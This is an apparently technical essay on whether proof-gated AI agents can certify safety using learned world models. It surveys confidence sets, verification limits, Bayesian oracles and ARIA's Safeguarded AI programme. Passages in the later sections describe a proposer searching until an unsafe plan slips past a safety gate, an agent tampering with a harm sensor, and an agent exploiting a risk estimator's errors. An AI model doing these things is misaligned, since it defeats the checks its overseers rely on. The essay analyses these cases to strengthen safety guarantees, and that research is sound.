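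Seo and Bajcsy (2026), in *Modeling Latent Disturbances for Robust Decision-Making in World Models*, come closer to a confidence set. At each latent state and action, their method, LUCID, puts a ball around the latent model's prediction. The ball contains every distribution over next states that is within some radius of the prediction in Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ. A further condition removes latent states that look unlike the training data. The robot then chooses actions that stay safe under the worst of the remaining dynamics.

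The method sets the radius using held-out recordings. It measures the divergence between each prediction and the latent distribution that the encoder produces once it receives the next image. The radius is the conformal quantile of the largest divergences, one from each recording. A new recording from the same source therefore stays inside the ball at every step with the stated probability. Dependence between neighbouring frames is not a problem because each recording counts as a single sample.

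In a simulated car whose steering reversed at random, the failure rate was 3.8 per cent with the robust safety filter and 11.4 per cent with a filter that used the ordinary predictions. On a real Franka arm, the robust filter reduced failures from 44 to 13 per cent. These are useful gains, but neither line of the safety inference is proven. The first requires the new recordings to resemble the calibration recordings, and they may not, because the filter changes what the robot does. It also covers only the encoder's representation of the next image, so it doesn't account for an obstacle that the encoder ignores. The second requires finding the worst dynamics in the ball. LUCID trains another network to find them, and that network may miss them.

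### Bounding the error of the latent model itself

Engineers can also try to measure how much a latent model's transition probabilities and rewards differ from those of the real environment, instead of covering individual outcomes. Delgrange (2026), in *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably*, calls this difference the abstraction error and cites earlier work with colleagues on latent models whose abstraction error can be measured. Engineers can use samples from the running policy to bound an average version of the error. A model checker, a program that computes the probability of events such as collisions in a given model, can then analyse the latent model in place of the environment.

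An average error is enough here if the average is over the states the policy visits. Suppose the cart follows a fixed routine and visits each state with a stable long-run frequency. Over those states, the model's probabilities for the next state are wrong by 0.0001 on average. In the earlier argument, the model and the world ran side by side and separated with probability at most ε at each step. If the cart starts from a typical state of its routine, they now separate with an average probability of at most 0.0001 per step. After 1,000 steps, the model's probability of a collision is therefore wrong by at most 10 percentage points, even if the model is badly wrong in some rarely visited states.

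A guarantee tied to one policy doesn't carry over to another, because the new policy may visit states that the old one rarely reached. Delgrange writes that current estimates of abstraction error are conservative and often assume a fixed distribution of data or a fully explored set of states. In Delgrange's example, a delivery robot trained mostly in a warehouse's main corridor discovers a shortcut that it has rarely used. Its world model predicts that the shortcut is safe, but the training data contain none of the forklift traffic there. Delgrange proposes that agents update their error bounds as they move, and that the verifier mark such a route as uncertified.

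## Assumptions that would restore a usable confidence set

A verifier can certify the delivery robot's shortcut only by assuming something about the dynamics that connects the shortcut to the corridor the robot has already learned. Several such assumptions are plausible enough to consider. They differ in how much they narrow the confidence set, how many dimensions anyone has used them in, and whether data could show that they are false.

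### Known physics with a few unknown numbers

The most effective assumption is that the engineers know the equations and lack only some of the numbers in them. Suppose a van loses speed in one second through its brake and through air drag, which grows with the square of the speed:

v′ = v − b·u − c·(v/10)² + noise.

The equation is not linear in v, but the engineers know v and u at every step, so they can write the speed lost, v − v′, as a weighted sum of two known features, u and (v/10)², plus noise. Only the weights b and c are unknown, so this is linear regression and the confidence ellipsoid for linear models applies. Suppose the engineers record 100 one-second trials of coasting at 20 metres per second and 100 of full braking at 10. With R = 0.1, B = 10, λ = 0.0001 and δ = 0.05, the ellipsoid gives the speed lost in full braking at 30 metres per second to within 0.16 metres per second,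 although no trial went above 20.

Li, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Exponential Family Model-Based Reinforcement Learning via Score Matching*, treat the general form s′ = Wφ(s, a) + noise, where φ is a list of known features and W is an unknown matrix, and extend it to a wider family of random dynamics. The estimate still comes from a ridge regression, and the confidence set is still an ellipsoid. Its width depends on the number of entries in W, not on the number of possible states, so the method can handle fairly complex machines. In a rigid robot arm, for example, the torque needed for a given motion is linear in ten numbers per link (its mass, three for its centre of mass and six for its inertia), so a seven-link arm has 70 unknowns, not counting friction. The paper assumes an oracle that can find the best plan over the whole ellipsoid, and leaves open the hard problem of how to do this.

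The framework allows some features to come from a neural network, as long as the network is fixed in advance. This alone does not restore the guarantee for a latent world model, because we would also have to know that the true dynamics have the assumed form in exactly those features.

The engineers can refute the van's equation with data under any conditions they test. If drag grew with the cube of the speed, enough trials at a third speed would show that the equation's predictions were wrong. But tyres can lose contact with a flooded road above a certain speed, and trials on a dry road at 20 metres per second give no sign of this. An engineer who uses the equation in a proof assumes that no such change occurs anywhere the plan may take the van.

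### A limit on how fast the model's error changes

Engineers who can't write down a system's equations can assume smoothness instead. The kernel method of Brogat-Motte and colleagues requires the probability density of the state to have more derivatives as the number of state variables grows. The half-cheetah's 17 state variables would require more than 8.5 derivatives, while the paper's experiments used a two-dimensional system. Assuming a Lipschitz constant requires less smoothness, but in many dimensions the confidence band is very wide unless the constant is small.

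Knuth, Chou and colleagues (2020), in *Planning with Learned Dynamics*, get a small constant by applying it to the model's error instead of to the dynamics. Let f be the true dynamics and g the trained network, and suppose that the error f − g changes by at most L per unit of distance. If every point of a region lies within a distance b of some training point, and the largest error at those training points is e, then the error anywhere in the region is at most

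ε = L·b + e.

In a one-dimensional example from the paper, L is 0.19, b is 0.36 and e is 0.12, so ε is 0.19. Even if the dynamics are steep, the remaining error is nearly flat when the network has captured most of that steepness, so a measurement some distance away still bounds it.

The planner stays inside a trusted region made of balls around the training points, and the controller corrects for error at every step. Suppose the plan passes through the states x₁, x₂ and so on, and the real machine arrives within ε of x₁. The controller then picks the action for which the network predicts x₂ exactly, so the real machine lands within ε of x₂. The same holds at every later step, so errors do not build up, however long the plan is. The method requires at least as many controls as state variables. An arm with separately controlled joint speeds qualifies, but the warehouse cart does not, because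 its one brake would have to correct both its distance and its speed.

Knuth and colleagues tested the method in simulation.

| System | State variables and controls | Samples for training and for estimating L | Error bound ε | Largest deviation from plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-dimensional test system | 2 + 2 | 9,000 + 1,000 | 0.215 | 0.199 |
| Quadrotor near hover | 6 + 6 | 9 million + 1 million | 0.134 | about 0.01 |
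| Robot arm | 7 + 7 | 2,475 + 275 | 0.111 | 0.038 |

In a second test, the arm moved from below a table to above it 20 times without a collision, and its largest deviation was 0.107, just under the bound of 0.111. When a quadrotor followed plans made without regard to the trusted region, it strayed from them by more than 10 on average, even with feedback.

The quadrotor's bound is small even though its data were sparse, with nine million samples in 12 dimensions amounting to fewer than four along each axis. It is small because the estimate of L was 0.216, so a training point 0.6 away adds only 0.13 to the error. The arm needed far fewer samples because it stayed close to movements an expert had recorded.

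The guarantee therefore depends on L. To estimate it, Knuth and colleagues draw random pairs of points, compute the slope of the error between the two points in each pair, and keep the steepest slope in each batch. Extreme-value theory describes how such maxima approach the true limit, so they fit a curve to the maxima to estimate that limit, then add a margin. They need three constants of this kind, each with a stated probability of 97.5 per cent, and multiply the probabilities to get about 93 per cent for the whole guarantee.

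These percentages hold only as the batches become infinitely large. Any finite number of pairs can miss a small enough steep spot, which leaves the maxima unchanged and the estimate and its test of fit looking just as good. An engineer who relies on the estimate therefore assumes that there is no narrow bump of the kind described earlier. The estimate also requires independent samples from the whole region, so someone must already have tried actions there safely. It fails for random dynamics too, because two different outcomes from the same input give an infinite slope.

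Even so, this assumption seems the most usable for a neural network, because it comes down to a few numbers that a single bad trial can prove wrong. However, the networks in the experiments had only one or two small components and predicted physical states rather than images.

### Dynamics that shrink errors

Dynamics are contracting if, whenever two copies of a machine start in different states and take the same actions, each step shrinks the distance between them to at most c times its previous value, for some fixed c below 1. If each one-step prediction is off by at most ε, the total error then stays within ε/(1 − c) for a plan of any length. Contraction does not limit ε, so a proof would still need a bound on the one-step error.

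The two assumptions work well together. If the network g contracts distances by a factor c and the error f − g has Lipschitz constant L, the triangle inequality shows that the true dynamics f stretch distances by at most c + L. With L = 0.216 and c = 0.7, the factor for the real machine is at most 0.916. Engineers could in principle prove the value of c by analysing the network, so only L would have to be assumed.

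This argument works in any number of dimensions, but many machines don't contract. Two carts that start ten centimetres apart at the same speed and brake identically stop ten centimetres apart, so c is at least 1. Feedback can make such a machine contract. The correction that Knuth and colleagues use is an extreme case, since the network predicts the same next state from every state near the plan. The contraction is then a property of the machine and its controller together, so a new controller needs a new proof. A pair of trials that drift apart refutes contraction, but pairs that converge confirm it only for the states they passed through. Elsewhere, small differences may still grow, as when two nearly identical steps by a walking robot end with its foot on a kerb in one case and beside it in the other.

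### Sparse and modular structure

The race car's model has 45 inputs, and a grid with gaps of 0.01 in 45 dimensions needs 10^90 samples. If each coordinate of the next state depends on only three of the inputs, a grid for one coordinate needs a million samples, and separate grids for 45 coordinates need 45 million. The engineers may not know which three inputs matter, but a computer can go through all 14,190 possible triples.

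Independence is most plausible between separate objects. Two warehouse carts affect each other when they collide, but a million recorded trips without a collision might show no effect of one cart's brake on the other's motion. The proof has to rule out collisions, so it can't assume that the carts are always independent. It is safer to assume that they don't affect each other while they are more than ten centimetres apart, but the proof must then also show that they stay that far apart.

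Data cannot establish even this premise in every situation, because the data will contain no sign of an influence that begins only in an untested situation. Physics gives a good reason to accept the premise for two carts on a solid floor, but the reason is weaker if the carts share a radio channel, which can carry one cart's fault to the other at any distance.

Pixels rarely have this structure. Moving one cart changes thousands of them, and the same pixel may show the cart in one frame and a shelf in the next. A camera-based model has to recover the objects from the image before it can use sparsity.

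### Hidden states that a camera reveals

*Reinforcement Learning under Latent Dynamics* (Amortila, Foster and colleagues, 2024) studies worlds in which a hidden state follows its own dynamics and generates each image at random. Its main condition is that two different hidden states never produce the same image, so a perfect decoder could recover the hidden state from any single image. The learner does not know this decoder but has a list of N candidates that includes it.

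If there are few hidden states, the number of possible images is no longer a problem. Amortila and colleagues cite algorithms whose number of samples grows polynomially with the number of hidden states and with ln N, where N is the number of candidate decoders, regardless of how many images are possible. Ten positions in front of a shelf are still ten states, even though a small colour camera can produce 10^29,592 different images. But the ln N term can be large. If each candidate decoder is a network with 300 million 16-bit weights, ln N is about 3.3 billion.

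Amortila and colleagues prove that, for most of the well-studied classes with more complex dynamics, an agent that can learn the hidden dynamics directly cannot always learn them from images with an overhead of only about ln N. Their counterexample holds even though the learner knows the hidden dynamics completely. There are N branching trees with N leaves each. Every episode starts at the root of a random tree, and the learner earns a reward only by reaching the leaf whose number matches the tree's. The images show the tree's number shifted by a fixed, unknown amount. Each episode tests one possible shift, so with 1,024 trees the learner needs about 512 episodes on average, whereas ln N is only about 7. One of the classes that fail is defined by a bounded eluder dimension and a further condition, so a small eluder dimension in the hidden state may not help an agent that sees only images.

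The example is less discouraging for a proof-gated agent. Suppose the matching leaf causes damage instead of giving a reward. Before any test, each leaf is dangerous under one of the possible shifts, so the gate approves none. But a single harmless trial rules out one shift, and every tree has a leaf that was dangerous only under that shift. The gate can now approve those leaves, although the agent still knows almost nothing about the true shift.

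Amortila and colleagues also identify a general condition under which learning through images works. There must be one fixed distribution over hidden states such that no action in any state makes a next state more than C times as likely as it is under that distribution. The number of samples needed then grows polynomially with C and the number of actions. If the dynamics are deterministic, C is at least the number of states that can come next, because each of them has probability 1 after some action. If the hidden state has 17 coordinates with ten levels each, there could be 10^17 such states. The sample requirement therefore depends on the number of hidden states instead of the number of images, and may still be enormous.

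Engineers can test the decoder if they learn the hidden states afterwards, for example from motion-capture cameras in a laboratory. With this information, Amortila and colleagues can convert any algorithm for the hidden dynamics into one that works from images. Their method runs the original algorithm for K episodes in each of T rounds and updates the decoder between rounds. The extra loss is at most 2K/T times a bound on the decoder's expected number of mistakes. If the total reward is at most 1, K is 1,000 and the bound is 200 mistakes, guaranteeing an extra loss of at most 0.05 takes 8 million rounds.

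The assumption fails when different hidden states produce identical images, as when a wet patch looks dry or a brake that the camera never sees is worn. Even where it holds, these theorems guarantee only a good policy after enough learning, not an error bound at each state and action. Proving such a bound would require combining a trusted decoder with one of the confidence sets for physical states.

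### The cost of checking every member

Even with a valid confidence set, someone must show that a plan is safe under every member. For the warehouse cart this took one calculation, because the weakest brake was always the worst case. A set of neural networks generally has no obvious worst member, and checking the plan against even one network can be hard.

In 2017, Katz and colleagues proved that verifying properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete. Nobody knows a method that solves every problem of this kind quickly, and most computer scientists believe that none exists. The idea of the proof is to turn a logic puzzle into a network. Each input stands for a statement, with 0 for false and 1 for true. The clause "x or y or not z" becomes

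1 − ReLU(z − x − y),

which equals 1 if the clause is true and 0 if it is false. Two more ReLUs for each input compute |x − ½|, which reaches ½ only if x is exactly 0 or 1. The sum of all these outputs can reach its maximum only if some choice of true and false satisfies every clause. A verifier that could always decide quickly whether a network's output can reach a given value would therefore solve all such puzzles quickly.

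This result concerns the hardest networks. A ReLU network is linear once we know which of its units are on, but 300 units have about 10^90 possible on-off patterns. Modern verifiers avoid checking most of these patterns by computing bounds on every unit. These bounds often show that a unit stays on or stays off for all the inputs in question, so the verifier only has to split the remaining units into cases.

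An annual competition for neural network verification tools gives an idea of the network sizes that developers attempt. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports 8 teams and 25 sets of problems, and the competition grew to 11 teams and 30 sets a year later. The table shows some of the networks listed in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026). The organisers set these sizes as problems, and the tools did not necessarily solve every one.

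| Network | Parameters | Inputs | Property to prove |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quadrotor controller with learned dynamics | 275 | 6 | The controller is stable |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 5 | The turn advice obeys safety rules |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | Tiny pixel changes leave the label unchanged |
| Image generators | 500,000–68 million | 5 | The image shows a vehicle at about the requested distance |
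| VGG16 image classifier | 138 million | 150,528 | Small pixel changes leave the label unchanged |

The number of parameters is a poor guide to what a proof-gated agent could check. VGG16 has almost half as many weights as V-JEPA 2's robot predictor, but its verification problems concern small changes to a single photograph, whereas a proof about a plan must cover a whole range of states and follow the predictions through many steps. The closest problem in the table, the quadrotor with learned dynamics, has 275 parameters.

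Image generators are one way to keep the number of inputs small. The verifier varies only a distance and four numbers that describe the surroundings, and the generator turns these into an image. A proof then covers every image the generator can produce from the chosen ranges of these five inputs. Applying the proof to a real camera requires the further assumption that the generator can produce the images the camera will record.

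Proofs over many time steps usually involve smaller networks. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition in which four tools analysed 12 machines controlled by neural networks. In one problem, a controller with five layers of 20 neurons must keep a car at a safe distance for five seconds after the car ahead slows down. The controller is a network, but written equations describe how both cars move. With a neural world model, the dynamics are a network too. If its weights are also uncertain, the verifier must vary them as extra inputs, and V-JEPA 2's predictor would add 300 million. Sasaki and colleagues write that verification methods still face obstacles with very large networks.

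Delgrange describes the same difficulty in safe policy improvement, which accepts a new policy only if it is an improvement under every model that fits the data. The method works for finite tables but doesn't scale to general spaces. Rounding is another problem because many verifiers reason about exact real numbers, while the computer that runs the network rounds its results. Ladner and colleagues report that the verdict on a borderline case can change with the details of the arithmetic, so a proof that passes by a tiny margin may not hold for the network when it runs.

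### Three kinds of obstacle

Some obstacles to a usable confidence set would remain even with perfect theory and unlimited computing power. Others come from how theorists prove their bounds or from how long checking takes.

| Obstacle | Kind | What could remove it |
|---|---|---|
| A hazard between tested points leaves the data unchanged | No algorithm can avoid it | An assumption that excludes the hazard, or a test close enough to it |
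| Smooth-looking data do not justify a narrower honest band | No algorithm can avoid it | A narrower class of possible dynamics |
| Counting every weight makes the set too wide, even at recorded inputs | Proof technique | A finer measure of the class of networks |
| Bounds based on the eluder dimension assume the worst order of tests | Proof technique | An analysis of the tests the agent really chooses |
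| Lower bounds on regret concern finding the best action | Proof technique | Theorems about certifying a single plan |
| Verifying a large network over many inputs and steps | Computing cost | Faster verifiers, or networks designed for easy checking |
| Checking a plan against every member of the set | Computing cost | Sets with an easily found worst member |

A large eluder dimension can result from a real lack of information, as with the single ReLU unit, or only from a bad order of tests, as with the brake whose load limit is unknown. Before giving up on a class of dynamics, we can therefore check whether the obstacle would remain if the agent chose its tests well and had to certify only one plan.

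### Are real environments benign?

The worst examples arguably hardly ever occur outside proofs, because real objects obey physical laws that are mostly local and repeat from place to place. Amortila and colleagues start from the observation that simple hidden dynamics often lie behind complex images. If hazards were scattered through the world as arbitrarily as the caps in a 20-dimensional sphere, no trained network could predict anything new, yet such networks control real robots. In experiments by Knuth and colleagues, an arm with 14 inputs and fewer than 3,000 samples never strayed beyond its bound. Verifiers have also been useful despite the worst-case hardness of verification.

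Demanding a proof without assumptions would also be unreasonable. Brogat-Motte and colleagues point out that learning is impossible without prior assumptions, and engineers certify bridges by assuming limits on the strength of steel. On this view, a proof-gated agent should rely on regularities in the world, as every other machine does.

I find this convincing as an explanation of why learned models work, but it does not supply the missing premise.

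Good predictions in most situations support a claim about average error, but a planner searches for the situations where the model predicts badly. These can be ordinary, like the forklift traffic on Delgrange's shortcut.

An assumption must be specific enough for a checker to use in a proof, such as "the error changes by at most 0.216 per unit of distance in this region" or "carts more than ten centimetres apart do not affect each other". "The environment is benign" is too vague for any step of a proof to follow from it. Someone must also vouch for the assumption. A steelmaker can vouch for a beam's strength by testing samples from the same batch and adding a safety factor, and engineers can often do something similar for physical states and simple machines. For the learned features of a large video model, nobody yet knows which property to assume, or how far a test in one scene supports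 it in another.

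## What a proof-gated agent can and cannot conclude

Even without such a property, a proof-gated agent can construct valid proofs about a large video model, because a trained network is a mathematical object. To conclude that an action is safe in the real world, it needs four premises.

1. The checker is sound: it accepts a proof only if the conclusion follows from the stated premises.
2. The specification captures the harm: every outcome that people would count as the harm violates the written definition of "safe".
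3. The true dynamics lie in the set M, with probability at least 1 − δ over the data.
4. The plan is safe under every member of M, from every starting state that the sensor readings allow.

Together they imply that the plan causes no harm, with probability at least 1 − δ.

Premise 1 is well supported. Dalrymple and colleagues note that a few hundred lines of human-written code are enough to check a proof, even though finding one can take an enormous search. Premise 2 can be easy or very hard to satisfy. One inequality defines "the cart does not touch the shelf", but people disagree about what counts as harming someone. Premise 4 can require more computing time than anyone has, but this failure is safe because an agent that finds no proof does not act.

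A neural world model leaves premise 3 unsupported because a single network, or an ensemble of five, almost certainly does not include the true dynamics. If premise 3 is false, the agent may still find a valid proof, pass the check and act. The checker cannot catch this mistake because it tests only whether the proof is valid, not whether its premises are true.

### Ten thousand tries at the gate

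Suppose a gate isn't based on a valid confidence set and passes each unsafe plan with probability 0.1 per cent, independently of the others. If the proposer submits 10,000 unsafe plans, about ten pass, and the agent executes one of them. The chance that none passes is about 1 in 22,000. Even a proposer that isn't malicious can cause this by submitting plans until one passes.

Having safe plans among those that pass may not help much, because planners choose the plan with the best predicted result, and that may well be one that passes by mistake, like the cart's shortcut over the wet patch. If 90 safe plans and 10 unsafe ones pass, a random choice is unsafe one time in ten, but a planner's choice could be unsafe more often.

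A confidence set with δ = 0.1 per cent behaves differently, even though it may give each unsafe plan the same chance of passing.

| | Independent error for each plan | One confidence set |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a particular unsafe plan passes | 0.1% | at most 0.1% |
| Average number that pass out of 10,000 | 10 | at most 10 |
| Chance that at least one of 10,000 passes | 99.995% | at most 0.1% |
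| Chance that at least one of a million passes | almost 100% | at most 0.1% |

If the confidence set M contains the true dynamics, no unsafe plan can pass, however long the proposer searches. If it does not, all 10,000 unsafe plans may pass.

Marginal coverage gives no such protection, because its misses can fall on different plans and a search can find them. It may not guarantee the 0.1 per cent in the first column either. Suppose prediction sets miss 0.1 per cent of all outcomes, and one query in a hundred is an unsafe plan. If all the misses fall on unsafe plans, the gate passes one unsafe plan in ten, or 1,000 out of 10,000. Policy shift can raise that share.

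Engineers could try to make the error rate so low that even a long search is unlikely to find an unsafe plan that passes. To keep the chance that any of 10,000 unsafe plans passes below 1 per cent, they need an error rate of about one in a million. To show this with 95 per cent confidence, they would have to test about 3 million independent unsafe plans and see none pass. Even that result would be weak evidence about a proposer that learns from its rejections, because its later plans no longer resemble the test plans. Wang and colleagues add that a world model gives weaker evidence about a policy if the two are not independent, and that components that share data and representations can fail together.

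### How risk adds up over many actions

A robot that acts once a second takes 3,600 actions an hour. Suppose each action needs a new guarantee, and each guarantee has an independent 0.1 per cent chance of failing. The chance that every guarantee holds for the first hour is below 3 per cent. A failed guarantee doesn't always lead to an accident, but it means the agent has no proof that the whole hour was safe.

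To keep the total chance of a failure during the shift below 1 per cent, each guarantee may fail at most once in 2.9 million actions. Showing this with held-out tests would take about 8.6 million independent trials without a failure. Applying the same 1 per cent limit to a year of 250 shifts would take more than 2 billion.

With a confidence set M, the risk has two parts. The first is δ, the risk that M is wrong, which counts only once. The second is η, the proven limit on the chance of an accident under every member of M, which is added at every action. With δ = 0.5 per cent and η = one in ten million, the total risk for a shift is at most 0.8 per cent. Over 250 shifts, the first part is still 0.5 per cent, while the second grows to 51 per cent. Even perfect knowledge of the dynamics would not remove the second part, because it comes from randomness in the world.

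Counting δ only once also assumes that the dynamics stay the same. Brake pads wear, so the cart's engineers may have to collect new data and build a new set every month. Twelve sets a year at 0.5 per cent each bring the first part to about 6 per cent.

Dalrymple and colleagues suggest running a system for a limited time, after which it must pass verification again or shut down. This shortens each proof and allows a new model when conditions change, but the risks from successive periods still add up.

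### How earlier designs supplied the environment premise

The Gödel machine, which Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed in 2003, takes its description of the environment as an axiom. It is a program that may rewrite any part of itself, including its proof search, once it has proved that the rewrite will yield more reward than continuing to search. Its designer supplies axioms about the hardware, the initial program, the rewards and the environment. An environment axiom limits how future inputs can depend on past outputs. One of Schmidhuber's examples is that the inputs come from an unknown but computable probability distribution.

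This axiom is plausible because it excludes so little, but that also makes it too weak to prove that a cart will stop, since a world in which every brake fails at noon is also computable. If the designer instead added the cart's braking equation as an axiom, proofs would be easier to find, but their conclusions would hold only if the equation were correct. In either case, Schmidhuber's optimality theorem is relative to the axioms.

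Nathan Fulton and André Platzer added checks that run while the machine operates. Their 2018 work starts from a model in hand-written equations and a formal proof that certain actions are safe in that model. One monitor checks that the learning agent proposes only those actions, and a second compares each observed movement with the model. If a movement doesn't fit, the proof no longer applies, and the agent may experiment with other actions. In 2019, they extended the approach to several candidate models. The agent discards any model that its observations contradict and takes only actions that are safe under all the others. The guarantee again requires one of the candidates to be accurate.

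This kind of monitor can detect that premise 3 has failed, but only after the machine has moved, which is too late for the cart on the wet patch. Monitoring a latent model is harder because if the encoder ignores an obstacle, the predicted features can match the observed ones until the robot hits it.

Dalrymple and colleagues treat the world model as a separate component that people should be able to inspect. They rank the options from 0 to 5 by how much safety each would give if it worked. Level 1 is a trained black-box simulator, level 3 is a causal model that human experts have fully audited, and level 4 is a model formally verified as a sound simplification of physical law. Level 5 has no world model, because the specification must hold in every possible world. A claim about which commands a program can issue might reach level 5, but a claim that a moving cart will stop cannot, because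 the brakes don't work in some possible worlds.

### A Bayesian set of theories

Dalrymple and colleagues also propose Bayesian inference as a remedy for confident errors in new situations. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024), Bengio, Cohen and colleagues prove what such a method could guarantee. The method has four steps.

1. List a finite or countably infinite collection of theories. Each gives probabilities for all observations and for harm after any action. Give each theory a prior probability.
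2. Update these probabilities by Bayes' rule after every observation.
3. Rank the theories from most to least probable. Keep a theory if its probability is at least α times the combined probability of itself and every theory above it.
4. For a proposed action, find the highest probability of harm under any theory that remains. Reject the action if this exceeds a threshold.

If α is smaller than δ times the prior probability of the true theory, then with probability at least 1 − δ the true theory stays in the set at all times. The highest risk predicted by any theory in the set is then at least the true risk, for every action at once. The data need not be independent, so the agent may choose its own actions. This guarantee is uniform coverage, with the remaining theories as M, and its proof uses the same kind of betting argument as the proof for the ellipsoid in linear models.

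The guarantee depends on a lower limit on the prior probability of the true theory, which the data do not provide. Suppose the prior gives 50 per cent to a floor that is dry everywhere, 1 per cent to a floor with a wet strip between the test points, and 49 per cent to theories that the data later rule out. The first two theories fit the data equally well, so the wet-strip theory has a posterior probability of 1/51, or about 2.0 per cent. With α = 0.02 and δ = 0.05, the method discards the wet-strip theory, whose 1 per cent prior is too low for the theorem to cover, since it covers only theories with a prior above 40 per cent. To cover the wet-strip theory, α must be below 0.0005. The theory then stays in the set, and the gate rejects any plan that would be too dangerous if the theory were true.

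For neural networks, the required α is extremely small. If the theories are all possible settings of 300 million 16-bit weights with equal priors, 1/α is a number with more than 1.4 billion digits. A wrong network stays in the set until the evidence against it is roughly that strong, and one that errs only in untried situations stays in the set forever. A prior that favours simple theories would help if the truth is simple. But the proof still requires one of the theories to be exactly right, and Bengio and colleagues list removing this requirement as an open problem.

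One test of the method used a simulated game with ten actions. Ten hidden bits determine the average reward of each action, and a reward above a threshold causes an explosion that ends the game. All 1,024 settings of the bits have equal priors, so a guarantee at δ = 0.05 requires an α below 0.00005. With α close to zero, explosions were rare, but the gate rejected almost every action. With α close to 1, it rejected few actions and explosions were frequent. At that setting, it usually underestimated the risk of actions with a true explosion risk of 50 per cent. Even a gate that used the true theory allowed many explosions when its risk threshold was 10 per cent, since a 10 per cent risk at each of 25 steps gives a 93 per cent chance of an explosion.

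Bengio and colleagues prove a second bound for independent observations that does not use α. It holds only after an unknown number of observations, so an agent can't tell when it can rely on the bound. The "dishonest" confidence bands in regression have the same weakness.

The method can also include uncertainty about what the records of harm mean. One theory may predict when harm occurs, while another predicts when a sensor records it. Both fit the data equally well as long as the sensor works, so a small enough α keeps both. If the first theory also counts tampering with the sensor as harmful, the gate can reject the agent's first attempt to tamper.

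Computing these probabilities exactly is impractical for rich collections of theories, so Bengio and colleagues suggest training a neural network to estimate them. The theorem does not cover the network's errors, and the researchers ask how to correct for them and how to stop the agent that proposes actions from learning to exploit them. This is the search problem again, with the risk estimator as the gate.

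### Critics and defenders of guaranteed safe AI

Dickson (2024) argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that such proofs will not give strong guarantees about the physical world in the near term. In one example, engineers formally verified the onboard software that helped land the Perseverance rover on Mars. The proof showed that certain bugs were absent but did not show that the landing would succeed. About half of all Mars missions have failed. By one analysis, software accounts for roughly a fifth of the risk, and proofs about the code cannot remove the rest.

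Two of Dickson's other objections concern premises 3 and 4. Dickson argues that to predict whether a new virus will harm people, a model would have to simulate the human body's roughly 36 trillion cells over several years. In 2022, a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one unusually simple cell. The model would also need the body's starting state. Google researchers' map of about a millionth of a human brain took up 1.4 petabytes. The talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* similarly argues that proofs about DNA would need something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

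Dickson raises a problem that the four premises leave out. A buyer who receives a valid proof about a DNA synthesis machine must still check that the machine on the bench matches the one in the proof, down to its circuits. The buyer has no direct way to check this for a chatbot on a distant server. Dickson concludes that such proofs would require continuous physical inspection.

A reader replying to Dickson's post objects that the DNA example is aimed at a broader claim than Dalrymple and colleagues need. Their paper includes narrower goals, such as a synthesizer that provably cannot produce certain listed pathogens. That requires a proof about the machine and the list, but no simulation of the human body. But the paper also proposes proving that the risk of harmful applications of a given sequence stays below a set limit, and Dickson's objection applies to that.

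Dalrymple and colleagues anticipate the objection that the world is too complex to model. They answer that a world model can include its own uncertainty, and that every safety method relies on assumptions, which a world model at least makes explicit. Both points seem right, though stating an assumption doesn't show that it is true.

They also reply that an AI system dangerous enough to carry out complicated plans reliably would have to operate in a world predictable enough to model accurately. This argument supports the existence of an accurate predictor, but the results on regression show that a predictor can be accurate without anyone being able to give a valid bound on its error. An agent can also succeed by correcting mistakes as it goes, without accounting for every outcome in advance as a proof must.

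The talk *Provably Safe AI* describes a successful proof about learned behaviour. Researchers trained a network to add numbers, used an automated tool to extract its algorithm as Python code, and proved that the code adds any numbers correctly. A learned algorithm therefore need not remain a black box. But mathematics defines addition exactly, so the proof does not need premise 3. Extracting readable code from a world model would make its predictions easier to check, but would not show that they match the world.

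Part of the dispute is about the word "guarantee". Dalrymple and colleagues accept a bound on risk relative to a stated model as a guarantee, while Dickson judges their proposals against a promise about the world itself. In practice, they disagree about which systems anyone can model well enough. Dickson has the stronger case for human bodies and open societies, while the defenders have the stronger case for software and simple machines.

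### ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme in 2026

The best-funded test of these ideas to come out of the dispute so far is a programme run by the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public funder. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* gives the programme's budget as £59 million. ARIA originally planned to combine scientific world models with proofs in a "gatekeeper", an AI system that would reduce the risks of other AI agents. It wanted guarantees like those people expect of nuclear power and passenger aviation.

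The programme has since moved towards software. Ammann writes in *Safeguarded AI*, the programme thesis of May 2026, that ARIA moved £18 million from machine learning to tools for mathematical modelling and proof. ARIA also cancelled a planned second call for projects on machines and other physical systems, although the first group of projects will run to completion. It now funds eight cybersecurity projects, whose targets include code on millions of Android devices and the containment of AI agents. Ammann has taken over as director from Dalrymple, who stays on as technical adviser. The programme is due to end in late 2027.

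ARIA attributes the change to the speed of AI progress and does not mention trouble with learned dynamics. Ammann adds that international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. Still, the new focus avoids much of the difficulty with premise 3. The rules of a programming language are written down, so nobody has to infer them from data to prove something about code, although the proof still assumes that the hardware follows them.

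Ammann still names physical systems, including energy grids and supply chains, as possible applications of the programme, and plans tools that check at run time whether observations fit the mathematical model of the environment. As AI systems take over the search for proofs, she expects trust to depend increasingly on specifications and assumptions, and wants people to audit both carefully. For a neural world model, that audit would have to include premise 3.

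### What the agent can still do

An agent that cannot support premise 3 for its neural world model has five main choices, each of which replaces the premise with a weaker one.

| Choice | What the agent must still assume | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Prove a weaker statement | Only that its own hardware and software work, if the statement concerns its commands | The statement may not rule out the harm |
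| Restrict the domain | The agent stays in a tested area that does not change | Fewer tasks |
| Monitor and fall back | The fallback works even when the main model is wrong | Lower speed and wider margins |
| Use a model written by people | The equations hold and the sensors report the state correctly | Expert labour, and few suitable environments |
| Decline to act | Doing nothing is safe | The benefit of the task |

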